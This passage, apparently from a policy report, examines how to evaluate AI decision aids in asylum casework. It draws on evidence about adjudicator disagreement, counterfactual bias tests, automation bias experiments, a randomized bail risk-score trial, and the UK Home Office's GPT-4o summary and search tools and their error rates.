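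*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) uses far more data. HealthBench is a test of medical AI in which physicians decide whether a model's answer meets a stated criterion. The study covers 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians, who disagreed on 22.5 per cent of cases. Differences in the physicians' strictness accounted for only 2.4 per cent of the variation in their decisions, and the choice of criterion accounted for 15.8 per cent. The remaining 81.8 per cent was specific to the case, or to how a particular physician judged it on that occasion. The study can't separate these two because physicians did not grade the same case twice.

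Missing context or an ambiguous question multiplied the odds that physicians disagreed by 2.55. If physicians split on 20 per cent of clear cases, for example, they would split on about 39 per cent of cases with either problem. Genuine medical uncertainty had no effect (odds ratio 1.01), because the physicians were grading answers and can agree that an answer handled an uncertain question well. The effect of missing context is a reason for an asylum panel to complete the files before asking adjudicators to compare them. This would not remove most of the disagreement, since missing information explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in the medical data.

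An asylum authority still has to give Mariam one answer, and a majority vote doesn't always produce a clear one. Suppose three adjudicators must decide whether she is telling the truth and whether the police acted because of her political opinion. Anna says yes to both and would grant asylum. Ben believes her but thinks the police only wanted money. Carla thinks the police persecute strikers for their politics but doesn't believe Mariam was one. A majority accepts each point, so the answer would be "grant" in a key built issue by issue. But a majority would also refuse the claim, so the answer would be "refuse" in a key built from final decisions. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox.

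Each case needs one decision, which is a good reason to give someone the authority to decide, but tests of the aid can still record disagreement. If adjudicators disagree about a legal rule, such as how much documentary evidence to demand, a tribunal or official guidance should settle it, because applicants are entitled to the same rule. If they disagree about what to make of Mariam's evidence, the evaluator should keep each adjudicator's answer and report the aid's results separately for files where they disagreed, as Elangovan and colleagues did with X-rays. Official guidance can make a common mistake compulsory, but if the individual answers are on record, an evaluator can at least rescore the aid when the rule changes.

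### Changing a detail that should not matter

An evaluator can also test an aid without a panel by copying a file, changing one legally irrelevant detail, and running the aid on both versions. If a claim has only one right answer, and the aid recommends granting one version and refusing the other, one of the recommendations must be wrong.

*MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) is a test like this for anti-Muslim bias, and one of its tasks is to summarise refugee claims. It has 1,200 prompts, each in five versions that are identical except for whether they describe the person as Muslim, Christian, Jewish, Hindu or secular. The evidence in the decision tasks is deliberately ambiguous, so that either recommendation would be defensible and a small bias could change the result. The paper labels the figures in its main results table as illustrative placeholders, so it provides a useful design but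 no reliable evidence yet about any particular model.

Their main measure for the decision tasks is the average absolute difference between paired scores. This is above zero even for an unbiased model if its answers vary from run to run. Suppose an aid ignores religion and recommends granting asylum half the time at random. Single runs on two versions of a file differ by 50 points on average. Averaging five runs of each version still leaves a difference of about 25 points. An evaluator should therefore run the same version twice to measure the random variation, and report which group the differences favour, as Mohammad and Sheikh propose to do.

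Finding a detail that is irrelevant to an asylum claim is harder than it looks. Religion can be the basis of a claim, and in some countries a Christian convert faces dangers that a Muslim neighbour does not. Changing Mariam's religion would be a fair test only if the police treat union members of all faiths alike. Changing her level of education or her command of English would be safer, as long as the rest of the file still made sense.

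Researchers can also vary many details at once and use regression to estimate the weight of each. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) compared people's choices between immigrant profiles with those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older OpenAI models. Being male counted against an applicant in all three cases, with coefficients of −0.13 for people, −0.34 for GPT-3.5 and −0.52 for GPT-4. But coefficients in this kind of analysis also grow when choices are more consistent, so the models may not have given gender more weight than people did.

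Comparing the details with each other avoids that problem. When people made the choice, trying to speak English and failing counted against an applicant about three quarters as much as a college degree counted in their favor. For GPT-3.5 the ratio was about 1.4, and for GPT-4 about 1.2. A country may choose to consider language and education when it selects economic migrants, but neither affects whether Mariam has a well-founded fear, so an asylum aid with these tendencies would fail the test.

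An aid that ignores the file and recommends refusing everyone would pass a test that changes only irrelevant details. So the evaluator should also change details that matter. If the new version makes clear that the police beat Mariam only to extort money, an aid that identifies the legal grounds of a claim should no longer list political opinion.

### Appeals and internal reviews

Appeals give an evaluator free second opinions, but only on decisions that somebody contests. Claimants who win have no reason to appeal, and those who lose may lack a lawyer or give up. Norris could use Canadian appeals to measure disagreement because the court assigned its judges almost at random. An evaluator who simply counts the refusals a court overturns can't rely on random assignment, and the count covers only refusals that were appealed.

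A raw appeal rate can reveal little about how many decisions are sound, as US veterans' benefits illustrate. The Board of Veterans' Appeals decides about 100,000 disputes a year, and veterans can appeal its decisions to a specialist court. At a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *Examining the VA Appeals Process* (2024), the Board's vice chairman testified that veterans leave over 92 per cent of its decisions unappealed. The court sends back about 80 per cent of those they do appeal, according to Curda's testimony for the GAO, *VA Disability Benefits* (2023). So about six of every 100 decisions go back. The share of all decisions with a flaw serious enough for the court to return them could therefore be anywhere from about 6 per cent, if all 92 unappealed decisions were sound, to about 98 per cent, if none were.

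It is also unclear whether a returned case was wrongly decided. The vice chairman said that 78 per cent of appeals are sent back without a judge seeing them, under agreements between lawyers, usually for a fuller explanation. When judges rule on the merits, they uphold about 500 decisions a year and reverse one or two dozen. But court officials told the GAO that the agreements generally involve an acknowledgement that the agency made an error or needs more information. The share of cases sent back therefore overstates how often the Board reached the wrong result, but counting only reversals would miss many real mistakes.

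Test sets built from appeals have the same limits. *ImmigrationReason* (2026), a structured dataset for research on legal reasoning, covers only US immigration cases that reached an appeal.

An authority can avoid the selection problem by reviewing a random sample of its own decisions. The Board did this between 2003 and 2016, when a team of staff attorneys reviewed a random 5 to 10 per cent of draft decisions. If they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, tested whether the reviews worked. Because the selection was random, any later difference between reviewed and unreviewed cases in how often veterans appealed, or how often the court sent cases back, would be due to the review.

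Ho and colleagues found no appreciable difference between reviewed and unreviewed decisions in nearly 600,000 cases. Yet the Board was reporting an accuracy rate of 91 to 95 per cent, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019). SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article by two of the researchers, adds that the review team found defective reasoning at one-sixth the rate the court did in the same decisions. When veterans appealed decisions that the review team had called free of error, the court still sent back three quarters of them. The selection problem could distort this last figure, because veterans with good grounds are more likely to appeal, but it does not affect the comparison between reviewed and unreviewed decisions.

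The researchers blame a conflict of purpose, because the reviewers were supposed to find errors but each one lowered the accuracy rate that the Board presented to Congress. By 2023, according to Curda's testimony, reviewers counted only errors that the Board considered "undebatable", and most of the team had to agree. The judge could then ignore their advice, and nobody checked whether the judge had corrected the decision. In the 2022 fiscal year, the team found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts under the newer appeals system, which gave an accuracy rate of 91.9 per cent. The GAO also asked the Board to study how consistent its judges were, but the Board refused, citing judicial independence.

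A decision aid would probably do well in a review like this, because the reviewers don't count any error that somebody could defend. An asylum authority would learn whether the aid causes blatant mistakes, but not whether it makes adjudicators more likely to disbelieve people like Mariam.

The UK Home Office grades its asylum decisions and interviews internally, and wants at least 75 per cent to receive one of the two best grades. *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026), by the UK's immigration inspectorate, ICIBI, reports that the main decision-making units had missed this target for more than two years. According to EIN, an immigration law information service, the National Audit Office's *An analysis of the asylum system* (2025) reported a 42 per cent rate of significant errors or outright fails in a sample from May 2025.

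Comparing these grades from before and after a new aid's arrival would be a poor way to judge it. *A quick one from me on the stats*, by thoughtsonimmigration, explains that the Home Office introduced a new grading method in October 2022 but still published a single figure, 52 per cent, under the old approach for 2023/24. In *Asylum* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, the minister Alex Norris said that the department had delayed the next year's data while it reviewed its method and thresholds. A change in the score could therefore come from the aid, the caseworkers or the grading.

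The sample can also leave out whole categories of claim. ICIBI's earlier *An inspection of asylum casework*, which covered June to October 2023, found that 22 per cent of decisions since June 2022 were withdrawals, and that only one of these had gone through formal quality assurance. If an aid led caseworkers to treat more claims as withdrawn, reviewers who skipped withdrawals would miss it.

The Home Office could avoid most of these problems by copying the random selection in the veterans' study. It would randomly choose which files caseworkers handle with the aid, and have reviewers grade both groups of files under the same scheme without knowing which group was handled with the aid. The result would measure the aid and the caseworkers together, because a bad summary does less harm when the caseworker still reads the transcript.

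## How people decide when an aid advises them

How much harm a bad summary does depends on whether the caseworker also reads the transcript, so an evaluator has to study how people use an aid's output as well as the output itself.

### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias means following a system's output when other available information shows it to be wrong, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Suppose Mariam's detention is recorded as nine days in a summary but eleven in the transcript. If the caseworker relies on the summary and accuses her of changing her story, psychologists call this an error of commission. An error of omission occurs if the summary leaves out the second visit and the caseworker never looks for it.

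*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites earlier research in which complex tasks and time pressure made people rely too much on software. Asylum caseworkers face a lot of both. Some people show the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, and prefer human judgment even when they have clear evidence that an algorithm is more accurate.

Selective adherence means that people follow a system's advice mainly when it fits what they already believe. An officer who distrusts applicants from Mariam's country might act on every fraud flag in those applicants' files but dismiss the same flags in others. The officer's overall rate of agreement with the aid could look acceptable, even though the flags harmed only that group.

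Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran experiments in the Netherlands to test whether people defer to algorithms more than to human experts, and whether they follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. In one experiment, participants received a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some read that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Participants did not follow the algorithm any more than the expert, so the experiment gave no evidence of automation bias. In a second experiment, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

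A third experiment, with civil servants, again found no automation bias, and it found no selective adherence either. But it took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had used an algorithm that helped them wrongly accuse thousands of families of fraud. The researchers suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. The comparison with a human expert also can't detect people who defer too much to both the expert and the algorithm.

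### Telling a correction from deference

At a bail hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, the prosecution wanted a man with three pending misdemeanour cases to pay $300 for his release, and his lawyer wanted him released on a signature. PBS Wisconsin reports that the official thought it a close call and decided to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment", a risk score that favoured releasing him on a signature. The score may have prevented a mistake, or the official may simply have deferred to it.

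If researchers knew the right answers, they could count the decisions that the advice corrected and subtract those it made wrong. Without the answers, they cannot tell the two apart. Suppose adjudicators agree with an aid on 60 per cent of files before they see its advice and 75 per cent afterwards. The decisions on the extra 15 per cent of files could all be corrections or all be new mistakes.

An evaluator can get round this by planting errors that can be checked against the file. The evaluator takes an old or invented file, so that no real claimant is at risk, and prepares one accurate summary and one that omits the second police visit. Each caseworker receives the transcript and, at random, the accurate summary, the faulty one or no summary. The evaluator then asks what evidence there is that the police are still looking for Mariam, and checks the answers against the transcript, as when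 testing the summary itself.

The group without a summary is important because people also overlook things in long transcripts. Suppose 80 per cent of that group mention the visit, compared with 95 per cent of those with the accurate summary and 50 per cent of those with the faulty one. The accurate summary then raises the figure by 15 percentage points, and the faulty one lowers it by 30. On these numbers, the aid would do more good than harm if it left out such a fact in fewer than one in three summaries.

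A test like this probably understates automation bias. Caseworkers who know that someone is watching may check more carefully than usual, and planting many errors puts people on their guard.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* examined a US child-welfare hotline where staff used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault had produced wrong scores for some of the calls. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. This is encouraging, but the staff could compare the score with the caller's account and other records, which an asylum caseworker who reads only the summary cannot do.

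Researchers can also give many adjudicators the same file and randomly vary the advice. Suppose 70 per cent of them grant asylum when the aid recommends a grant, and 40 per cent when it recommends a refusal. The advice must have caused the 30-point gap, because the file is identical. If Mariam's claim has one right answer, one of the two recommendations is wrong. If she should get asylum, 60 per cent of the adjudicators advised to refuse it made an error. If she should not, 70 per cent of those advised to grant it made an error.

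The same reasoning gives a minimum error rate for any such experiment. Let *g* be the share who grant asylum when the aid recommends it, and *r* the share who grant it when the aid recommends refusal. Among adjudicators given the wrong advice, the error rate is 1 − *r* if asylum should be granted and *g* if it should be refused. Both are at least *g* − *r*. If the law allows either decision, nobody has made an error, but Mariam's result still depends on a recommendation the researcher chose at random.

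Adding a group that receives no advice would show whether the aid influences decisions more in one direction than the other. If 65 per cent of that group grant asylum, a recommendation to refuse lowers the grant rate by 25 points, while a recommendation to grant raises it by only 5. Repeating the experiment with a claimant of a different nationality, in a claim where nationality makes no legal difference, would test for selective adherence.

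Random advice is wrong half the time on files with one right answer, but a real aid may be right much more often. An authority would therefore have to combine the adjudicators' tendency to follow advice with separate evidence of how often its own aid is right.

### A risk score in real bail hearings

Researchers in Dane County randomly varied whether officials deciding real cases saw any advice. Soon after an arrest, a court commissioner decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which costs nothing, or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula turns these scores into a recommendation of a signature bond or cash bail.

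In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered the cases as they arrived, and staff gave the commissioner a printout of the score only if the number was even. The same commissioner could have the score in one case and not in the next. In every case, the commissioner also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added details about the person's job or family. The researchers followed 1,891 people after their first hearing in the trial.

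Imai and colleagues found that showing commissioners the score had little overall effect on their decisions. Commissioners chose a signature bond in 705 of 943 cases without the score and in 705 of 948 cases with it. But the score changed who received one. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) found in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that commissioners' decisions matched the recommendation about 70 per cent of the time when they had not seen it, and 5.6 percentage points more often when they had. An asylum authority that compared only grant rates with and without an aid could miss a similar change.

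Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, report that judges agreed with one such score 70 per cent of the time whether or not they saw it, so most of the agreement among judges who saw it was not obedience.

To find out whether the score made decisions more accurate, the researchers had to deal with selective labels. A commissioner can make two kinds of mistake. One is to give a signature bond to someone whom the police then arrest for a new crime, which researchers can observe. The other is to require cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, which they can't. Imai and colleagues' counts, converted to rates per 1,000 cases, show how Ben-Michael and colleagues got round this:

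| Result | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 224 | 213 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 524 | 531 |
| Cash bail | 252 | 256 |

Nobody knows how many of the people in the bottom row would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, but the method requires only the difference in unnecessary cash bail between the groups with and without the score. Because staff supplied the score at random, both groups should contain the same share of people who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. With the score, 7 more of them per 1,000 received a signature bond, so 7 fewer must have faced unnecessary cash bail. There were also 11 fewer signature bonds for people who went on to commit a new crime.

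These differences are too small to distinguish from chance in a trial of this size, where the margin of error on the combined figure is about 70 per 1,000 either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data, adjusted for the characteristics of each case, and found no significant change in accuracy overall or for any group of arrestees they examined. Imai and colleagues had earlier found hints that the score made commissioners more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men.

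The method assumes that the score affects defendants' behaviour only through the commissioner's decision. This is not quite true if the commissioner mentions the score in front of the defendant, as at the hearing PBS Wisconsin describes, though hearing about a score probably changes few defendants' behaviour. Commissioners may also have learned from the cases with a score how to judge those without one, which would make the score's effect look smaller than it is.

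The accuracy of the score alone is harder to estimate because the score never decided a case in the trial. A longer draft of the paper (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares the score's recommendations with the decisions of commissioners who had not seen the score. These commissioners gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the score recommended cash bail, and required cash from 89 for whom it recommended a signature bond. The researchers knew what the 195 had done after their release. For the 89, they calculated the best and worst possible results of following the score.

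Even with that allowance, following the score alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioners imposed, without clearly reducing the number of mistaken signature bonds. Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, was also harsher than the commissioners when given the same inputs as the score. But those inputs did not include the police officer's account or the lawyers' arguments, so this result is weak evidence of how a current model would do with the full file.

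Those results come from part of the trial. The final results, in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), show a clearer influence on some decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 58 per cent received a signature bond when the commissioner was not given the score, compared with 45 per cent when the commissioner was. Yet providing the score did not significantly change new crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities.

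Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations for the unchanged outcomes. The score may have been poor at distinguishing risky people from safe ones, and the type of bail may have made little difference to how people behaved. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of arrestees would misbehave under one bail decision but not under another. Unchanged outcomes are therefore not evidence that officials ignored the aid, since it can change decisions without changing outcomes.

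*End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), a county memo, announced that commissioners would receive scores for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020, four years before the final report.

An asylum authority could use random assignment, as the trial did, to measure how much an aid changes decisions, and for whom. It couldn't repeat the calculation in the table, because that depends on observing one of the two kinds of mistake directly, as researchers can in bail, and working out the change in the other. Researchers can observe neither kind in asylum, so an authority would need planted errors or blind reviewers to judge whether the changed decisions were better.

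### Risk scores in other courts

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges and that there is little sign of over-reliance. They cite Stevenson and Doleac's study of sentencing in Virginia, where the influence of a risk score declined over time. They also cite a review of 22 studies by Viljoen and colleagues, in which these tools reduced the odds of incarceration by 37 per cent. With that reduction, a court that would otherwise jail 50 of 100 people would jail about 39. But Viljoen and colleagues judged more than half of the studies to be at serious risk of bias.

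This evidence is less reassuring for asylum than it looks. A judge who gets a risk score still has to consider the file, and can ignore the score if they disagree with it. But a caseworker who gets a summary may read it instead of the file, and if it leaves out a fact they don't know about, they can't correct for that.

Frequent overrides aren't necessarily a good sign either. In Virginia, judges who departed from the advice tended to give Black defendants longer sentences. This resembles selective adherence, although the judges may have known relevant facts that the researchers did not. Angelova and colleagues, also in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review, studied 62 bail judges and found that some beat the algorithm when they overrode it. Those judges made good use of information it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances in the current case. Less successful judges often jailed people for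 having an out-of-state address, which doesn't predict misconduct particularly well.

### Judges with a language model

The largest recent experiment with judges and a language model took place in Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to one of three groups. One group received JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani case law and statutes, along with training in how to use it. Another received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. The third received only the general course. Only about a quarter of the judges were familiar with language models beforehand.

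Judges who received the specific training used the assistant four times as much as those who took the general course. The researchers could not link resolved cases to individual judges, so they compared districts that happened to have more or fewer trained judges. A district with the median share of trained judges resolved about 1,848 more cases a year than one with none, or 6.3 per cent of the average. Appeal rates fell slightly, and the quality of the judges' writing stayed the same or improved slightly.

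In the chat logs, judges mainly asked about legal concepts or requested help with drafting. The training moved them towards tasks such as improving or summarising a text, and away from open-ended legal questions, where false answers are more likely and harder to check. This is decent evidence that training changes how judges use a language model.

The experiment is weak evidence about over-reliance. A slight fall in appeals could mean that judges made fewer mistakes, or that well-written judgments persuaded more losing parties not to appeal. To measure over-reliance, the researchers could have had the assistant give some judges a wrong account of a statute in a mock case and counted how many noticed.

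### Officials who overrule the aid

Officials can also rely on an aid too little, as US immigration officials did when they overrode or altered the detention risk tool that Frankel describes. In 2020 detainees sued Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which runs immigration detention, alleging that the altered tool recommended detention for nearly everyone.

An auditor who looked only at agreement could mistake a change in the tool for a change in how officials decide. Suppose a tool recommends releasing 40 of 100 people, and officials detain 30 of those 40 as well as the other 60. They agree with the tool in 70 per cent of cases. If officials then alter the tool to recommend detention for everyone and still detain the same 90 people, agreement rises to 90 per cent. The auditor might diagnose automation bias, although the officials have not changed a single decision. To find the cause,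 the auditor would need a record of every change to the tool and would have to run the old and new versions on the same files.

### Does a human in the loop protect anyone?

Governments often answer worries about an algorithm by promising that a person will make the final decision, and some laws require it. The legal scholar Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such rules give false assurance, for two reasons. First, people are generally bad at overseeing algorithms. They follow poor advice, override good advice and follow advice selectively, according to their own prejudices. Second, the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the official who was supposed to catch it.

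Experiments give this argument some support. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe one by Green and Chen in which people predicted how defendants would behave. Those with an algorithm's advice were more accurate than those without it, but less accurate than the algorithm alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), a review of many such experiments, also found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

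Other evidence counts against Green's claim that people can't oversee decision aids. The hotline staff caught some of the wrong scores, and the Dane County commissioners spared people unnecessary cash bail that they would have faced under the score alone. In both settings, the officials had information of their own and were free to use it. Oversight may be much weaker where a caseworker depends on the aid for the facts and has a target to meet.

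Green's point about false assurance is stronger, because it holds even if some people oversee algorithms well. An agency can say that a person makes every decision without showing that this procedure catches errors. DHS reasoned this way when it exempted tools from its high-impact rules on the ground that they only support decisions.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and then to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public should be able to review both before the agency adopts the tool. For an asylum summary, the evidence could come from a test that deliberately leaves out a fact and measures how often caseworkers with a normal workload notice.

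### Remedies for over-reliance

One remedy is to make adjudicators record a provisional decision before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with making people wait for the advice or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance on wrong advice more than adding explanations did, but participants liked the most effective designs least. An adjudicator who has already decided may also be reluctant to change the decision when the advice is good. In an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, people changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after receiving an algorithm's advice.

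Deciding before seeing the aid's output makes sense when that output is a fraud flag or a recommendation. An officer could write down whether Mariam seems credible before learning that her account resembles forty others, and the authority would then have a record of how often flags change officers' minds. This approach makes little sense for a summary, because a caseworker would have to read the whole transcript before deciding and would hardly need the summary afterward.

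An authority could also withhold advice in cases where it does not help. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the Dane County data to look for the best rule for when to show the score. Their rule shows it only for people with fairly high scores and a warning about violence, and would have lowered the error rate by just one percentage point. Asylum authorities can't work out such a rule because they lack data on outcomes. They can still withhold whole types of output, such as a predicted chance of success, until somebody shows that adjudicators make better decisions with them.

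Linking every statement in a summary to its source makes errors of commission easier to catch. A caseworker who doubts that Mariam said nine days can click through to the transcript and find that she said eleven. But links don't help with omissions, because a missing fact has no statement to click on. To help with omissions, the software could mark the parts of the transcript that are missing from the summary so the caseworker can skim them. Links may also make people trust a summary without checking it. An authority can test for this by logging how often caseworkers open the links and measuring whether caseworkers with links catch more planted errors than those without.

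Changing working conditions may matter as much as changing the software. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which automation bias fell when people had to account for their decisions. A caseworker who has to explain in writing why they accepted a fraud flag will probably examine it more carefully, but only if they have time. If managers expect more decisions each day because the tool is faster, caseworkers may lose the time they need to check its output.

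People also rely on advice more sensibly when they learn how often it is right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites research in which telling people the correct answer after each case helped them judge both their own accuracy and the AI's. Asylum adjudicators almost never get such feedback. Interviews about over-reliance, such as those the Home Office held with its caseworkers, can't replace it, because people can't report an omission they never noticed. Practice files with planted errors could replace part of it by showing caseworkers, after each file, what the AI summary had left out or changed and whether they had missed it.

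## The Home Office's asylum summary and search tools

In 2024 the UK Home Office tested two decision aids with its asylum caseworkers, and it has since given both to all of them. It published a short account of the trials. Most of what outsiders know about the tools' everyday use comes from the department's answers to later questions from members of Parliament and campaigners.

### What the tools do

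The Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) tool writes short summaries of asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The Asylum Policy Search (APS) tool is a chat assistant that answers caseworkers' questions about other countries by finding and summarising the relevant parts of the Home Office's own country notes. Those notes are themselves summaries of reports from many other sources.

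Both tools run on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, which is based on a six-month investigation by Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation. The Home Office has publicly said only that it uses a large language model. It developed the tools with the company Methods Analytics, according to *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), an earlier policy paper by the group.

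The search tool reached every asylum caseworker in July 2025. The Home Office had planned to finish introducing the summary tool by January 2026, according to Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*, but the tool went live on 27 April 2026. Alex Norris, then the minister responsible, told Parliament the next day that caseworkers must still read all the evidence before deciding a claim. They must also open the full country note instead of relying on the search tool's answer.

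### The 2024 pilots

Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compares caseworkers who had a tool with colleagues who did not:

| | Summary tool | Search tool |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
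| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The summary tool's saving of 23 minutes was 32 per cent of the time that caseworkers without summaries spent reviewing a transcript, so they must have spent about 72 minutes and caseworkers with summaries about 49. The search tool saved 37 minutes, about 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. The government's estimate that the two tools together save around an hour per case looks like the sum of these savings. But the pilots took place in different offices, so neither measured the saving for a caseworker who had both tools.

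The time savings are plausible but rough. Caseworkers logged their own cases and knew they were trying a tool meant to save time. The Home Office chose offices because they were available rather than typical, and it did not report how it decided which caseworkers got the tool. If keener or faster caseworkers ended up in the test groups, some of the saving was due to them rather than the tool.

A technical specialist checked each summary before a caseworker saw it. The specialists removed 9 per cent of them for being inaccurate or missing information, and caseworkers handled those claims in the usual way. Ministers have since quoted the 9 per cent as the tool's error rate. The removals also affect every other result of the pilot, because caseworkers never saw the tool's worst summaries. The 23 minutes cover only caseworkers' time, not the time specialists spent checking. In live use, specialists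 check only a small sample, so most caseworkers get summaries that nobody has screened.

Another figure from the pilot, that 23 per cent of users were "not fully confident" in the summaries, represents six of the 26 caseworkers who answered the survey after the first phase. Another 34 did not respond, so the share among all 60 could be anywhere from 10 to 67 per cent. Only six of the 45 caseworkers in the second phase replied, and the Home Office left their answers out. Of the 26 first-phase respondents, 20 thought the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 11 thought it gave them the right amount of information. Some caseworkers complained that it did not show where in the transcript to find each point. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot version simple.

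### Why similar quality scores show little

The Home Office concluded that neither tool had affected the quality of decisions. It based this on a "dip-sample" of decisions that reviewers graded in Calibre, its internal quality system. Reviewers "sustained" a similar proportion of decisions in both groups and never blamed the tool for a decision they did not sustain.

A Calibre reviewer looks for errors in a decision and grades it from 1 to 5. Grades 1 and 2 mean the reviewer found at most minor errors, and grade 3 means at least one significant error. Grade 4 means a critical error but an outcome that is probably correct. Grade 5 generally means the outcome is probably wrong. In the year to March 2025, which covers all the pilots, reviewers gave 51 per cent of sampled decisions a grade 1 or 2 and 7 per cent a grade 5, according to figures that ICIBI, the immigration inspectorate, took from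 Calibre.

The Home Office did not publish how many pilot decisions the reviewers graded, what proportion they sustained, or what "sustained" means on this scale. Suppose it means any grade but the last, and that reviewers graded all 429 cases logged in the summary pilot. If about 7 per cent of decisions in each group were probably wrong, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 6 percentage points. The tool could have raised the share of wrong decisions from 7 to 12 per cent, and the difference would still have been within that margin. A dip-sample is smaller, and if reviewers graded 50 decisions from each group, the margin would be about 10 points. The similar scores therefore do not show whether the tool did no harm or a good deal of harm.

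Outsiders can't narrow this down because the Home Office refused a request for more information about its evaluation of the pilots, and the regulator, the ICO, upheld the refusal in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026).

Calibre's grades are also unreliable. ICIBI calculated that 54 per cent of decisions earned one of the top two grades in the year to October 2025, while the Home Office calculated 62 per cent, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two figures. Senior caseworkers are supposed to check the specialists who do the grading, but some offices skipped these checks. Where they took place, only 38 per cent of the checks on decisions had a satisfactory result. Random grading errors make the scores of good and bad decisions more similar, just as errors in an answer key make good and bad aids look alike.

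Calibre may miss the kind of error that a summary is most likely to cause. Suppose a summary leaves out the second police visit to Mariam's mother, and the caseworker refuses the claim in a letter that doesn't mention the visit. A reviewer who goes back to the transcript could notice the omission, but one who works mainly from the letter would see a coherent argument. Reviewers ask whether the caseworker considered every document, but the regular check doesn't cover the summary itself, so even a reviewer who notices the omission may not trace it to the tool.

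### Asking caseworkers whether they rely on it

To find out whether caseworkers relied too much on the tools, the Home Office interviewed 11 who had used summaries and 10 who had used the search tool. None of the 11 felt that a summary had influenced their decision. They also felt that it could not have, because the summary does not replace any stage of the process.

That last reason describes how the tool is supposed to work, so it isn't evidence of how people use it. Even if every caseworker could detect and admit over-reliance, 11 interviews would be too few to rule it out. If 24 per cent of users relied too much on summaries, a random group of 11 would include none of them about one time in twenty.

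The time savings raise doubts about whether caseworkers still read the full transcript. Sam Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, points out that the 23 minutes were saved on reviewing transcripts, and argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. This is slightly overstated, because a caseworker who interviewed Mariam a month ago may only need reminding, and anyone reads a 50-page transcript faster when they already know the outline. But caseworkers could have saved some of the 23 minutes by skipping pages. The Home Office could find out by recording which pages they open and for how long.

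### The live checks of 2026

Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries produced since the rollout. They passed 139, failed 45, and may have flagged the other 19 without failing them. Failed and flagged summaries go to a second review, and 30 of the 56 that had been through one failed it. Open Rights Group therefore gives two failure rates, 22 per cent after the first review (45 of 203) and 15 per cent after the second (30 of 203).

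If the 203 summaries were a random sample, the margin of error would put the failure rate for all summaries at about 16 to 28 per cent on the first figure, and the range for the second figure would be about 10 to 20 per cent. The Home Office has not explained how it chose the summaries. The true rate could be lower if specialists picked cases that looked difficult, or higher if they mostly saw short and simple interviews.

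The second review also shows how much the specialists disagreed. If all 45 summaries that failed at first were among the 56, the second reviewers must have passed at least 15 of them, or a third, on a task where questions of fact can be checked against the transcript. Nobody seems to have reviewed the 139 passes again. Correcting wrongful failures but not wrongful passes tends to make the failure rate too low, so 15 per cent is not necessarily a better estimate than 22.

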